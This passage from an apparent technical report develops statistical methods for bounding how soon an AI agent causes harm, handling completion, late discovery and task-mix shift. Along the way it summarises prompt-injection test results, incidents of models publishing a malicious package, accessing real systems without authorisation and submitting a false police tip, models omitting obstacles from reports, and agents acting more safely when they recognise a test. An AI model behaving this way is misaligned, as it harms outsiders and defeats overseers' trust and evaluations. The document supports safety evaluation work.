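In a new version of the deletion example, all 1,000 episodes have a limit of 200 steps. During the first 100 steps, 30 episodes cause harm, and another 500 finish at step 100. Of the 470 still running, 50 cause harm before step 200 and 420 reach the limit.

The cumulative incidence of harm at step t is the probability that harm occurs before step t and before any competing event. At step 200 it is 80/1,000, or 8%. If the evaluator treats the 500 finished episodes as censored at step 100, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of surviving to step 200 is 0.97 × 420/470, or 86.7%, so the implied probability of harm is 13.3%.

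Both calculations use the cause-specific hazard h(s), the probability of harm at step s among episodes that have neither caused harm nor finished before it. The cumulative incidence multiplies this hazard by the share of episodes still running:

F(t) = Σ P(still running at step s) × h(s), summed over all steps s before t.

The Kaplan–Meier calculation replaces the share of episodes still running with the larger share that would still be running if only harm could end an episode. Its harm rate is therefore never below the cumulative incidence.

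An operator can use the 8% to predict how often the agent will cause harm within 200 steps if it stops when its task is done. The 13.3% concerns a hypothetical harm time, the step at which harm would have occurred had the task continued. It is correct only if the finished episodes would have been as risky after step 100 as the ones that continued. They may have been safer, for example because short tasks are easier. Without assuming equal risk, the records show only that the hypothetical rate is between 8%, if none of the 500 finished episodes would have caused harm, and 58%, if all of them would have.

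It is also unclear what an agent would do at step 101 of a task it has already finished. An operator who wants more work from the agent gives it another task. If the new task has the usual 3% risk of harm in its first hundred steps, the 500 finished agents cause about 15 more harms, and the harm rate over 200 steps of work is 9.5%.

The cumulative incidence depends on how fast the agent works as well as on how dangerous it is at each step. If an update slowed the agent so much that no task finished by step 100, but the hazard at each step stayed the same, the incidence would rise from 8% to 13.3%.

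Other endings can also be either competing events or censoring, depending on what would happen in deployment.

| What ends the episode | The harm time is infinite if | The harm time is censored if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes or gives up | the operator leaves it at that | the operator sends the agent back to work |
| The step limit | the deployed agent has the same limit | the deployed agent may run for longer |
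| A sandbox crash | the deployed agent would crash there too and nobody would restart it | the crash comes from the test environment |
| An overseer's halt | the deployed agent has the same overseer | the deployed agent runs unsupervised |

An evaluator can apply this table only if the log says why each episode ended.

### What completion does to the lower bound

The cutoff method needs no change to handle completion. A finished episode keeps its planned limit as its censoring time, and its capped harm time is the cutoff, c₀. In the example, only 80 of the 1,000 capped times are below 200, so the 90% bound is 200 steps with a model that predicts the same step for every task. Treating completion as censoring would lower the bound to about step 168 if the later harms are evenly spread. Dropping the finished episodes would lower it to about step 140. Both mistakes waste information, but the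 bound remains valid here.

Completion can also remove the limit that the longest evaluation sets on the bound. That limit exists because the episodes still running at the end might all cause harm immediately afterwards, but finished episodes can't cause harm. Suppose the evaluator raises the step limit to 600, and by then 90 episodes have caused harm, 905 have finished and 5 are still running. Even if all 5 went on to cause harm, only 95 of the 1,000 harm times would be finite. The 100th smallest harm time is therefore infinite, and so is the 90% bound. This means that at least 90% of new episodes should finish without causing harm, however long they take. The argument needs no assumption about the hazard after step 600, but it depends on completion ruling out harm.

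### Predicting which event comes first

An operator may also want to know how an episode is likely to end. In *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, Yang and Zhao (2026) construct prediction sets for the first event by a fixed horizon. They used only simulated and medical data, so the case for applying their method to agents is theoretical.

With a horizon of 200 steps, an agent's episode can be labeled "harm", "completed" or "still running". A model gives each label a probability, and the prediction set contains every label whose probability reaches a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that the set contains the true label in, say, 90% of new episodes.

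The evaluator knows an episode's label if observation lasts until the first event or the horizon, whichever comes earlier. Complete-case calibration drops all other episodes. If a coin flip had set the limits in the example at 100 or 200 steps, the evaluator would know the labels of about 765 episodes.

| Label at step 200 | All 1,000 episodes | Episodes with a known label | The same, after weighting |
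|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 80 (8%) | 55 (7.2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Completed | 500 (50%) | 500 (65.4%) | 500 (50%) |
| Still running | 420 (42%) | 210 (27.5%) | 420 (42%) |

The weights are one over the probability that observation lasts until the first event or the horizon. Episodes that ended by step 100 have a weight of 1, and the rest have a weight of 2.

The unweighted harm rate of 7.2% is too low, so an evaluator with a permitted miss rate of 7.5% would wrongly accept 200 steps as a lower bound. Calibrating only on recorded harms gives a cautious bound because early harms are overrepresented among them. But when finished episodes also count as fully observed, early completions are overrepresented too, and in this example they outnumber the harms.

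Yang and Zhao found that complete-case prediction sets can have coverage above or below the target. In their main simulations, they gave the procedure a perfect model, with the true probabilities of every label, and set a target of 90%. When 54% of subjects had no event by the horizon, complete-case sets covered between 90.5% and 93.8%, depending on the amount of censoring. When only 22% had no event, coverage fell to 87.2%. Weighted sets stayed within about half a percentage point of the target.

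Whether the prediction sets become too large or too small depends on which cases are missing. Subjects with no event by the horizon need the longest observation, so censoring removes them most often. If most subjects have no event, the model gives that outcome a high probability, and these subjects are easy to predict. Without them, the calibration set is harder to predict than the population, and the prediction sets become larger than necessary. If few subjects have no event, the missing subjects are the hard ones, and the sets become too small.

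The censoring rate is a poor guide to whether weights are needed. An earlier paper recommended switching methods once censoring exceeds 40%, but with one deliberately flawed model, Yang and Zhao found that complete-case coverage rose from 89.7% at 40% censoring to about 92% at 70%.

Some of the tested models treat the competing event as censoring. In the agent example, such a model gives harm a probability of 13.3% and completion 51.5%, leaving 35.1% for "still running" instead of 42%. Complete-case coverage was clearly below 90% in 4 of the 48 simulated designs with this mistake, and the lowest figure was 89.2%. The mistake therefore did little damage to coverage in these simulations, even though the probabilities were wrong.

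### The penalty for a wrong censoring model

Weighted calibration has a finite-sample guarantee. Let m be the time of the first event or the horizon, whichever comes earlier. Let G be the true probability that observation lasts until m, and Ĝ the evaluator's estimate of it. Under conditionally independent censoring, and if every kind of subject has some minimum chance of being observed until the horizon, Yang and Zhao prove that coverage is at least

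1 − α − (1/2κ) × E|G/Ĝ − κ|,

where κ is the average of G/Ĝ. Being wrong by the same factor for every episode costs nothing, because only the relative weights matter.

Suppose the evaluator believes 60% of episodes have the long limit, but the coin gives it to 50%. For the 53% of episodes that end by step 100, both G and Ĝ equal 1. For the other 47%, G/Ĝ is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The average κ is then 0.92, and the penalty is 4.5 percentage points. If the limits are randomised, the evaluator knows G, so there is no penalty. Otherwise nobody can calculate the penalty from the data, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities.

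The proof must also account for the new episode's weight, which depends on when its first event will happen. The evaluator can calculate this weight for a candidate harm time, but not for the label "harm", which includes no time. Yang and Zhao therefore use the largest weight the new episode could have, which is the weight of an episode that lasts until the horizon. This can only make the prediction set larger.

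A censoring model that ignores the covariates can fail badly. In one simulation, 40% of subjects belonged to a group in which 30% had no event by the horizon and only 10% had long enough follow-up to show it. In the other group, the figures were 95% and 90%. Weights from a single Kaplan–Meier curve for both groups gave 82.9% coverage, the same as no weights. Weights from a separate curve for each group gave 95.0%.

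### When harm is the rarest label

A valid prediction set can be useless for safety. In the example, a set that lists "completed" and "still running" for every episode contains the true outcome 92% of the time but misses every harm.

Yang and Zhao found the same problem in a simulation where one cause accounted for 15% of events. With a single threshold, overall coverage was 90.2%, but the prediction set contained the rare cause in only 11.8% of the cases where it occurred. Calibrating a separate threshold for each label raised this figure to 91.4% and increased the average set size from 1.84 to 2.42 labels out of three.

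Among 238,057 breast-cancer patients in a US registry, a single threshold covered only 26.2% of deaths from other causes within five years, while separate thresholds covered 90.0%. Hardly any of these patients were censored before five years, so the single threshold's coverage was low because such deaths are rare.

For agents, separate thresholds would ensure that the set lists harm for at least 90% of harmful episodes. But the set might also list harm for most harmless episodes, so the operator still wouldn't know how likely harm is when the set includes it. If all weights are equal and there are fewer than nine harmful calibration episodes, the set always lists harm.

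### Harm that recurs or accumulates

A bound on the time to the first harm ignores everything that happens afterwards. If two agents expose a customer database at the same step, they have the same harm time, even if one closes it a step later and the other leaves it open for hours. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* instead predicts summaries of a whole history, such as a patient's days alive and out of hospital over a year. Its method, like the work on first events, was tested only on simulated and medical data.

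The method describes a history as movement between states, such as home, hospital and death. Death is an absorbing state, which a subject can't leave, so it fixes the rest of the history. For an agent, the states might be "database closed", "database exposed" and "finished". The summary could be the number of steps the database is exposed within a 200-step horizon, and the operator would want an upper limit on that number, such as 20.

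An evaluator often knows whether an episode stayed within the limit long before step 200:

- An episode with 25 exposed steps by step 150 has already exceeded the limit.
- An episode with 5 exposed steps by step 190 will stay within it, because at most 10 more can follow.
- An episode that closes the database and finishes at step 90 with 5 exposed steps is also within it, as long as nothing reopens the database.
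- An episode that crashes at step 150 with 5 exposed steps remains undecided, because the total could still reach 55.

The coverage determining time is the earliest time at which it is certain whether an episode stays within the limit. Each decided episode is weighted by one over the probability that observation lasts until that time, rather than until the horizon or an absorbing state. This makes the weights smaller and the estimates less erratic. For undecided episodes, a model uses the history so far to predict the probability of staying within the limit.

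We know whether an ordinary lower bound on the harm time holds as soon as harm occurs, the agent reaches the bound or the task is finished. If an agent finishes safely at step 40, we therefore know the answer for every bound above 40.

In simulations of repeated hospital stays, the study predicted both days alive and days alive out of hospital, using 400 calibration patients and a coverage target of 90%. With 60% censoring, standard weighting gave intervals for days alive out of hospital averaging 128 days wide. Weighting at the coverage-determining time reduced the average width to 75 days, and adding predictions for undecided patients reduced it to 52. Calibrating on complete data gave an average width of 50 days. The median widths hardly differed, so the gain came mostly from avoiding occasional intervals that covered almost the whole year. All four methods had coverage between 88.8% and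 89.9%.

The study also left an important risk factor out of the censoring model. Coverage fell to 78.4% with weighting alone but stayed at 91.1% when the method also used a correct model of the histories. When both models left out the factor, coverage was 72.7%.

The finite-sample guarantee is too loose for most agent evaluations. With 1,000 calibration episodes, at least a 50% chance of observing each episode to the horizon, and 90% confidence, it allows a shortfall of 22 percentage points even if both models are perfect. The method also assumes that censoring is unrelated to the history given the starting covariates, so it would not be valid if an overseer halted agents after their second exposure.

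The same approach can predict the most severe state that an episode reaches. An evaluator could rank the states from "no violation" through "reversible damage" to "irreversible damage". Unlike ordinary coverage, this would account for the severity of harm. The evaluator would again need a separate threshold for each state to keep the prediction sets from leaving out the rare, severe ones.

### Finished episodes that contain harm

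All of this assumes that a finished episode without a recorded harm is a safe one. This assumption can fail when the agent causes harm while completing its task. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, measured how often this happens under attack. They took 76 office tasks and planted hostile instructions in places such as uploaded files, web pages and tool descriptions, which gave 328 test cases. They ran each case once with each of 20 agents, which combined five language models with four agent programs.

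Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe, and 4,344 of the unsafe runs still completed the task. Among completed runs, 70.7% were unsafe. An evaluator who logged only task completion would have given an infinite harm time to those 4,344 unsafe runs. Checking the delivered result would still have missed 810 of them, because it contained no evidence of the unsafe behaviour.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because every case contained an attack. In some cases, an attempt also counts as unsafe even if the environment blocked it. Whatever the exact rates, completion and harm are separate facts about an episode, and the log has to record both.

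Harm can also come after the agent has stopped. In 25 of the 328 cases, the attack tried to make the agent write something harmful into memory, settings or other reusable files, where it could affect later sessions. Zhou and colleagues deleted this state after every run, so it could not carry over, but they could still count the write itself as unsafe.

Counting the write as the event is also the better choice for harm times. If the event were instead the first damage the altered file causes, the agent could finish its task before the damage occurred. The episode would then be recorded as completed without harm, and the damage might appear in a different episode, perhaps with a different agent. An evaluator who can't identify such writes reliably can keep the environment running for a fixed time after completion and measure the time to harm in hours instead of steps. Completion is then no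 longer a competing event, but the length of this extra period limits how large the bound can be.

The effects of an agent's action can come later than the action itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The model had been told it had no internet access, and it concluded the registry was part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An evaluator could date the harm to the upload or to the first installation, but only the upload is certain to fall within the episode.

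### Harm that nobody notices in time

Harm can also occur during an episode but be discovered much later. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

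The model's job was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but did not prohibit submitting forms. An evaluator who defines harm as breaking an explicit instruction might therefore record this episode as harmless. If harm includes giving false information to outsiders, the harm time is the step at which the model submitted the form. But for the 72 days until Anthropic found the tip, a dataset of such runs would have listed the episode as safe.

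Other harms have stayed hidden for longer. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 past cybersecurity runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found an earlier incident, from January.

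Late discovery of a harm makes a lower bound too high, because the evaluator counts the harmful episode as safe instead of just losing it, as with ordinary censoring. In the example with 80 recorded harms, the 200-step bound has an estimated miss rate of 8%. If more than 20 of the 500 finished episodes contained an unnoticed harm, the true rate would exceed the permitted 10%, and running more episodes would not reveal the error.

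One remedy is to calibrate only on episodes that are at least 90 days old, so that every harm discovered within 90 days counts, as the police tip would have. This restriction does not bias the sample if the starting dates are unrelated to risk, but it delays the bound by three months.

If the evaluator can't wait, they can use the same correction as for a classifier that misses unsafe responses, where s is now a lower bound on the share of harms discovered by the time of calibration.

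Estimating s is difficult because the evaluator knows the delay only for harms already discovered. Suppose half of all harms are discovered after 10 days and the other half after 100 days, and the evaluation began 60 days ago. Every recorded delay is then 10 days, so the evaluator would conclude that nearly all harms have been discovered, when half are still hidden.

A thorough audit of randomly chosen finished episodes avoids this problem, as long as the auditors can recognise the harm. If they check 200 of the 500 finished episodes in the example and find nothing, up to 1.5% of the 500, or about 7 episodes, could still contain a hidden harm at 95% confidence. Those episodes would raise the miss rate of the 200-step bound from 8% to 8.7%, which is within the permitted 10%. An audit of this size is far too small for rarer harms. The six harmful runs in Anthropic's July search amount to about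 one in 23,500, and at that rate an audit of 200 runs would have a more than 99% chance of finding none.

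## Reweighting when deployment has a different mix of tasks

The guarantees so far assume that new episodes come from the same mix of tasks as the calibration episodes. Deployment can change that mix even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 80% of the evaluation tasks are routine and 20% are privileged, meaning the agent has administrator rights. Harm occurs before step 200 in 4% of routine episodes and 24% of privileged ones, or 8% overall. With a 90% target and a model that predicts the same step for every task, the evaluator reports a bound of 200 steps.

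Customers then give the agent equal numbers of routine and privileged tasks. The harm rate before step 200 rises to 14%, so the bound covers 86% of episodes instead of the intended 90%. The evaluator can correct this without running new episodes by giving privileged episodes more weight in the calibration. Researchers have tested this correction on simulated and medical data, but not on agents.

### What has to stay the same

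The change in the example is a covariate shift, like the one the cutoff method creates by discarding short episodes. Evaluation episodes follow P(X) × P(T | X) and deployment episodes follow Q(X) × P(T | X). The mix changes from P(X) to Q(X), but P(T | X), the distribution of harm times for given covariates, has to stay the same.

Whether this premise holds depends partly on what the evaluator records. If they don't log which tasks are privileged, routine and privileged episodes appear to have the same covariates, and the harm rate for those covariates rises from 8% to 14%. No weights computed from that log can correct the bound. The premise also fails if the agent behaves differently on an identical task once deployed.

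Including too many covariates can also cause problems. A customer's name or the date perfectly distinguishes deployment tasks from evaluation tasks, so an evaluator who includes either one will find no evaluation episode that resembles deployment. Covariates that affect neither the harm time nor the length of observation are better left out.

### The combined weight

When the evaluator knows every censoring time, the cutoff method keeps only calibration episodes with C ≥ c₀. These now differ from deployment episodes for two reasons, the change of mix and the selection of long episodes. Their distributions are

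- usable calibration episodes: P(X | C ≥ c₀) × P(min(T, c₀) | X)
- deployment episodes: Q(X) × P(min(T, c₀) | X)

The last factor is the same in both lines, because censoring is conditionally independent and the harm-time distribution for given covariates hasn't changed. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the first factors at x is

(Q(x)/P(x)) × P(C ≥ c₀)/P(C ≥ c₀ | X = x).

P(C ≥ c₀) is the same for every episode and cancels, which leaves the combined weight

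w(x) = r(x)/P(C ≥ c₀ | X = x), with r(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The density ratio r(x) is the frequency of tasks like x in deployment divided by their frequency in evaluation. It is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for routine tasks and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for privileged ones. Suppose a random half of the routine episodes and a random quarter of the privileged ones have a limit of 200 steps, and the rest have a limit of 100. Of 1,000 calibration episodes, 400 routine and 50 privileged ones are then usable at a cutoff of 200. Harm occurs in 16 of these routine episodes and 12 of these privileged ones. The table shows the estimated harm rate before step 200 under different weights.

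| Correction | Routine weight | Privileged weight | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 28/450 = 6.2% |
| Censoring only | 2 | 4 | 80/1,000 = 8% |
| Density ratio only | 0.625 | 2.5 | 40/375 = 10.7% |
| Both | 1.25 | 10 | 140/1,000 = 14% |

Only the combined weight gives the deployment rate. If the harms are evenly spread over the 200 steps, the corrected 90% bound is around step 140 for a new routine task and around step 130 for a new privileged one. The bounds differ even though the model treats all tasks alike, because the procedure adds an infinite score with the new episode's own weight.

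P(C ≥ c₀ | X) describes censoring in the evaluation only. The weight does not depend on how long the operator watches deployed episodes, because the guarantee is about when harm occurs, whether or not anyone sees it. An operator who stops watching after 30 steps, or never watches, can use the same bound. Shin and colleagues assume that censoring for given covariates is the same in both populations, but their weight does not use this assumption. Their breast-cancer data may have violated it, since about 37% of the Rotterdam patients were censored and 56% of the German ones.

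Censoring in deployment can still distort the estimate of the task mix, Q(X). If an operator counts only finished episodes, long tasks will be underrepresented, so the operator should count tasks when they start.

### How many episodes the weights leave

By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, the 450 usable episodes count as

(400 × 1.25 + 50 × 10)² / (400 × 1.25² + 50 × 10²) = 1,000,000/5,625 ≈ 178.

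Even the figure of 178 episodes overstates the precision here. With 178 equally weighted episodes, an estimated harm rate of 14% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 3.1 points, because most of the weighted harms come from 12 privileged episodes.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) helps explain the difference. It proves that the coverage of a given calibration set depends on two properties of the shift. The first is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus one when the weights are scaled to average one. It is 1.53 in the example, and 450/(1 + 1.53) again gives 178. The second is the average weight in the most heavily weighted fraction of the deployment population, where the fraction equals the permitted miss rate. This average matters because the misses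 may all fall in that fraction, as most of them do in the example, among privileged tasks.

An evaluator who knows the deployment mix in advance can avoid most of this loss by making the chance of a long limit proportional to the density ratio, so that the two factors of the combined weight cancel. In the example, the evaluator would give the 200-step limit to every privileged episode and a random quarter of the routine ones. This produces 200 usable episodes of each type, all with a weight of 2.5, so the effective sample size is 400. That is more than twice the previous effective sample size, with 50 fewer long episodes.

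### Estimating the density ratio

With two task types, an operator can estimate r(x) by counting. Full prompts and tool sets come in too many combinations for counting to work, so Shin and colleagues train a random forest classifier to distinguish the covariates of the new population from those of the old one. If p(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x comes from the new population, the density ratio is proportional to the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)).

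Suppose the operator pools 1,000 evaluation tasks with 1,000 deployment tasks. Of the 700 privileged tasks in the pool, 500 come from deployment, so p is 5/7 and the odds are 2.5. Of the 1,300 routine tasks, 500 come from deployment, so the odds are 0.625. Calculating these odds takes only a description of each task, not harm times from deployment, so the operator can update the weights from month to month as the mix changes.

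Shin and colleagues multiply the weight in the p-value method for general right censoring by the density ratio:

w(x, t) = r(x)/P(C ≥ t | X = x).

They clip extreme values at 0.01 and 0.99 to keep a few subjects from dominating. If these limits apply to the classifier's probability, no density ratio can exceed 99.

The simulations used two covariates and shifted the test population towards subjects with shorter survival times. Across two error distributions, two sample sizes and censoring rates from 20% to 80%, coverage ranged from 89.0% to 96.0% with the correction and from 69.7% to 91.9% without it, against a 90% target.

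The shift is also too small to explain the whole gap. Coverage of the same intervals in two populations can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their covariate distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of covariate values. For this shift, the distance is at most about 0.16, so an uncorrected method that reached 90% without the shift would still cover at least about 74% with it, not 69.7%. With only 20% censoring, the uncorrected method covered at least 89.2% despite the shift. In the setting with the lowest coverage, the corrected method's intervals were also more than five times as long (107 units against 20), far more than a mild reweighting should produce. The simulations show that the corrected method stays near or above its target under heavy censoring, but they don't show that the density ratio is the reason.

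The comparison on breast-cancer patients involved a larger shift. Grade 3 tumours, the most abnormal kind, made up 76% of the Rotterdam cases but 23% of the German ones.

### Which guarantees cover the combined weight

When censoring times are known, existing theory is enough to correct the bound for a different mix of tasks. *Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes* (Bladt, 2026) extends the cutoff method to insurance contracts that cover two or more lives. Its proof uses a weighted conformal result that allows any target mix, provided that every kind of task in that mix can occur among the usable episodes. The deployment mix can therefore replace the evaluation mix. With exact weights, the corrected bound has at least 90% coverage in deployment, averaged over calibration sets.

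Candès and colleagues had sketched a similar weight for studying how long patients would survive if all of them received a treatment that only some received. They weight each treated patient with C ≥ c₀ by one over the product of the probability of being observed until c₀ and the probability of receiving the treatment. Here, being picked for evaluation corresponds to receiving the treatment.

Coverage is less clear under general right censoring. Yang and Zhao point out that Shin and colleagues give no coverage theorem for their combined weight. If the weights are known, though, the usual proof of coverage should work. Up to a constant, recorded harms follow P(X) × P(T | X) × P(C ≥ T | X), so the density ratio of deployment episodes to recorded harms is w(x, t). Each candidate time t also determines the new episode's weight, so the weighted p-value can be computed. Agent evaluations again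 require a cap on the harm time.

Ren and colleagues study a related case, survival under different medical treatments. They calibrate on the patients who received the treatment in question and whose event was recorded. Each patient's weight is one over the probability, given the covariates, of both receiving that treatment and having the event recorded. They prove that, as with the cutoff method, wrong weights lower coverage by at most half the average error in the scaled weights.

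An evaluator could multiply the weight by r(x) to target the deployment mix. But this weight depends only on the covariates, so the excess of early harms remains, as in the focused calibration of Davidov and colleagues. This excess makes the bound conservative. The guarantee needs no allowance for an unlucky calibration set, but the bound can be much too low when most episodes show no harm.

### When one or both factors are wrong

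Randomising the limits gives P(C ≥ c₀ | X) exactly, but an operator nearly always has to estimate the density ratio. The table shows how the estimated harm rate changes if the evaluator believes 40% of deployment tasks are privileged when 50% are, or believes a third of privileged episodes have the long limit when a quarter do.

| Mistake | Routine weight | Privileged weight | Privileged share of total weight | Estimated harm rate |
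|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 10 | 50% | 14% |
| Deployment mix | 1.5 | 8 | 40% | 12% |
| Long limits | 1.25 | 7.5 | 43% | 12.6% |
| Both | 1.5 | 6 | 33% | 10.7% |

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) treats wrong weights as the exact weights for some other mix of tasks, so the bound has its full coverage for that mix. In the real deployment, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes. With both mistakes, the calibration is right for a deployment with 33% privileged tasks, but the actual share is 50%, so coverage can fall short by up to 17 percentage points. The estimated harm rate is off by only 3.3 points because privileged tasks are 20 points riskier than routine ones, and an error of 17 points would require a gap of 100.

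The two mistakes reinforce each other here because both give privileged tasks too little weight. If the evaluator had instead believed that only a fifth of privileged episodes have the long limit, the mistakes would have partly cancelled, giving an estimate of 13.1%. Evaluators can't rely on mistakes cancelling, and even a perfect censoring model doesn't correct a wrong density ratio.

Censoring models are often simplified by ignoring the covariates. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026), which calibrates survival predictions from pathology, uses such a model, so all its censoring weights are equal. In the agent example, equal censoring weights would leave the density ratio as the only source of variation in the weights, and the estimate would be the 10.7% in the earlier table.

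Double robustness carries over. Coverage is approximately right in large samples if both factors in the weights are accurate, or if the model of harm times is. In the example, a perfect model would predict step 200 for routine tasks, where the cutoff limits the prediction, and about step 83 for privileged ones. These predictions would need hardly any correction, whatever weight each type gets.

However, the model has to be accurate on the tasks in deployment, which may be the ones it has seen least. Bladt's condition for this kind of protection already gives more weight to prediction errors on cases that are rarely observed for long. When the mix changes, each error is also weighted by the density ratio. In the example, errors on privileged tasks matter 2.5 times as much in deployment as in evaluation, and the model has only a few long privileged episodes to learn from.

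### Clipping large weights

Weights can be extreme even if the two mixes are almost the same. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, construct such a case, which is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose 99% of deployment tasks follow the evaluation mix, and the other 1% are of a kind that makes up one in 100,000 evaluation tasks. The density ratio for this kind is about 1,000.

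A calibration set of 1,000 episodes will usually contain no such task. The weights are then all equal and the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though the evaluator has no data on 1% of the deployment. Occasionally the set will contain one such episode, which then carries about half of the total weight. If harm occurs at step 5 of that episode, the bound drops to step 5 or below for every task.

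Clipping replaces every weight above a limit B by B. It makes the bound more stable but shifts the calibration to a slightly different mix. With weights scaled to average one, Wang and Goel measure the damage by the clipping bias,

Δ = 1 − E[min(w(X), B)],

which is the share of the total weight that clipping removes. The evaluator can estimate it from the covariates alone and then raise the coverage target by that amount, plus an allowance for estimation error. In the case just described, a limit of 10 costs about one percentage point, so the evaluator would calibrate at 91% instead of 90%.

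When the density ratio has to be learned, Wang and Goel apply the limit while fitting the ratio instead of afterwards, which also reduces overfitting. They prove that the calibration set then needs to grow only with B, not with the size of the true weights. They tested the method on synthetic data and a benchmark of wildlife photographs, both without censored outcomes. Coverage was more stable than with ordinary weights when a few weights were very large.

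Clipping does more harm than good when the heavily weighted tasks are common. The weights in the routine and privileged example are 0.56 and 4.5 when scaled to average one. Clipping them at 4 removes 5.6% of the total weight, so the target rises to 95.6% and the bound falls sharply. The effective sample size grows only from 178 to 195.

### Tasks that were never evaluated or never ran for long

The weighted guarantee requires that every kind of task in deployment could have appeared among the usable calibration episodes, a condition statisticians call overlap. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this condition for covariate shift in general and adds that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. For agents, overlap can fail in two ways.

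If deployment includes a type of task the evaluator never ran, the density ratio for that type is infinite. An exact procedure then gives those tasks a bound of zero, the only safe bound. A classifier with clipped probabilities instead gives them a large but finite weight, so the operator gets an ordinary-looking bound with no sign of the problem. This seems to have happened in the breast-cancer comparison. Of the 686 German patients, 81 had grade 1 tumours, the least abnormal kind, but none of the Rotterdam patients did. The intervals for those 81 extrapolate from patients with higher grades, so the theory doesn't support them, however good the overall measured coverage was.

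Suppose 5% of deployment tasks are of a new type and the bound fails for all of them. If the miss rate on the other tasks is 10%, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. If the operator assigns the new type a bound of zero, which in practice means supervising those tasks from the first step, the overall miss rate is 9.5%.

With free-text prompts, hardly any task is an exact repeat, so the operator has to decide how unfamiliar a task can be before it needs supervision. One workable rule is to supervise every task for which the classifier's odds exceed a limit, such as 10 to 1, and to compute weights only for the rest. The operator must set the limit without looking at the calibration set. Because the rule uses only covariates, the guarantee then applies to the remaining tasks, with Q(X) redefined as their mix.

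Reweighting also fails for tasks that the evaluator ran but always stopped before the cutoff. For example, an evaluator might stop all privileged episodes at step 100 as a precaution. P(C ≥ 200 | X) is then zero for these tasks, and no weight can make up for the missing episodes. The evaluator can lower the cutoff to fix this. With a cutoff of 100, all 1,000 episodes in the example are usable, and their effective sample size is 640. The remaining loss comes from the density ratio, which a lower cutoff doesn't change. To reduce it, the evaluator has to run more privileged tasks.

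### Bounds that hold for any mix

An evaluator who can't predict the deployment mix may do better to calibrate each task type separately. If the miss rate is at most 10% within each task type, it is at most 10% for every mix of them, so the evaluator doesn't need a density ratio.

In the example, the routine bound stays at 200 steps. The privileged bound is the fifth smallest of the 50 usable times, which is around step 80 if the harms are evenly spread. With the combined weights, the privileged bound of about 130 steps would fail in roughly 16% of privileged episodes, and a lower failure rate in routine episodes would offset this in the average. Separate calibration gives privileged tasks a lower but more reliable bound and lets routine tasks run for longer.

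The mix of tasks within each group can still change. If "privileged" covers both reading logs and changing passwords, and customers mostly ask for password changes, the group's harm rate may rise. Finer groups reduce this risk but leave fewer usable episodes in each. An evaluator with few privileged episodes can combine the two approaches by calibrating each group separately and using density ratios within it.

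## When the agent or its surroundings behave differently in deployment

Density ratios can correct a bound for a different mix of tasks in deployment, but not for a change in how the agent behaves on the same tasks. Suppose an update to the agent in the deletion example raises the rate of harm before step 200 from 8% to 16%, while customers send exactly the same tasks as the evaluator used. Deployment episodes then follow P(X) × Q(T | X) instead of P(X) × P(T | X). Every density ratio is 1, so reweighting changes nothing, and the 200-step bound has 84% coverage instead of the stated 90%.

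Recording the agent's version as a covariate doesn't help, because no calibration episode has the new version.

### Model and tool updates

Two tests of the same two OpenAI models gave opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In simulated cybersecurity work run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A lower bound calibrated on Sol could therefore be much too cautious for Astra in the first test and much too high in the second.

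A smaller update can also change the time to one particular kind of harm while overall scores stay similar. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But they more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on their work, and in early tests they were easier to persuade to break their rules. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal limits in response, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

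Changes in the agent's surroundings can have the same effect. In the supply-chain test, Astra's attacks became much less common when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. A tool update could instead make harm more common, for example if a delete command that used to move files to a recycle bin started erasing them.

### Agents that recognise an evaluation

An agent may also behave differently because it notices that someone is testing it. Suppose the agent in the deletion example recognises 60% of evaluation episodes as tests. It causes harm before step 200 in 2% of those episodes and in 17% of the others, which gives the overall rate of 8%. If it never suspects a test in deployment, the rate rises to 17%, and the 200-step bound has only 83% coverage.

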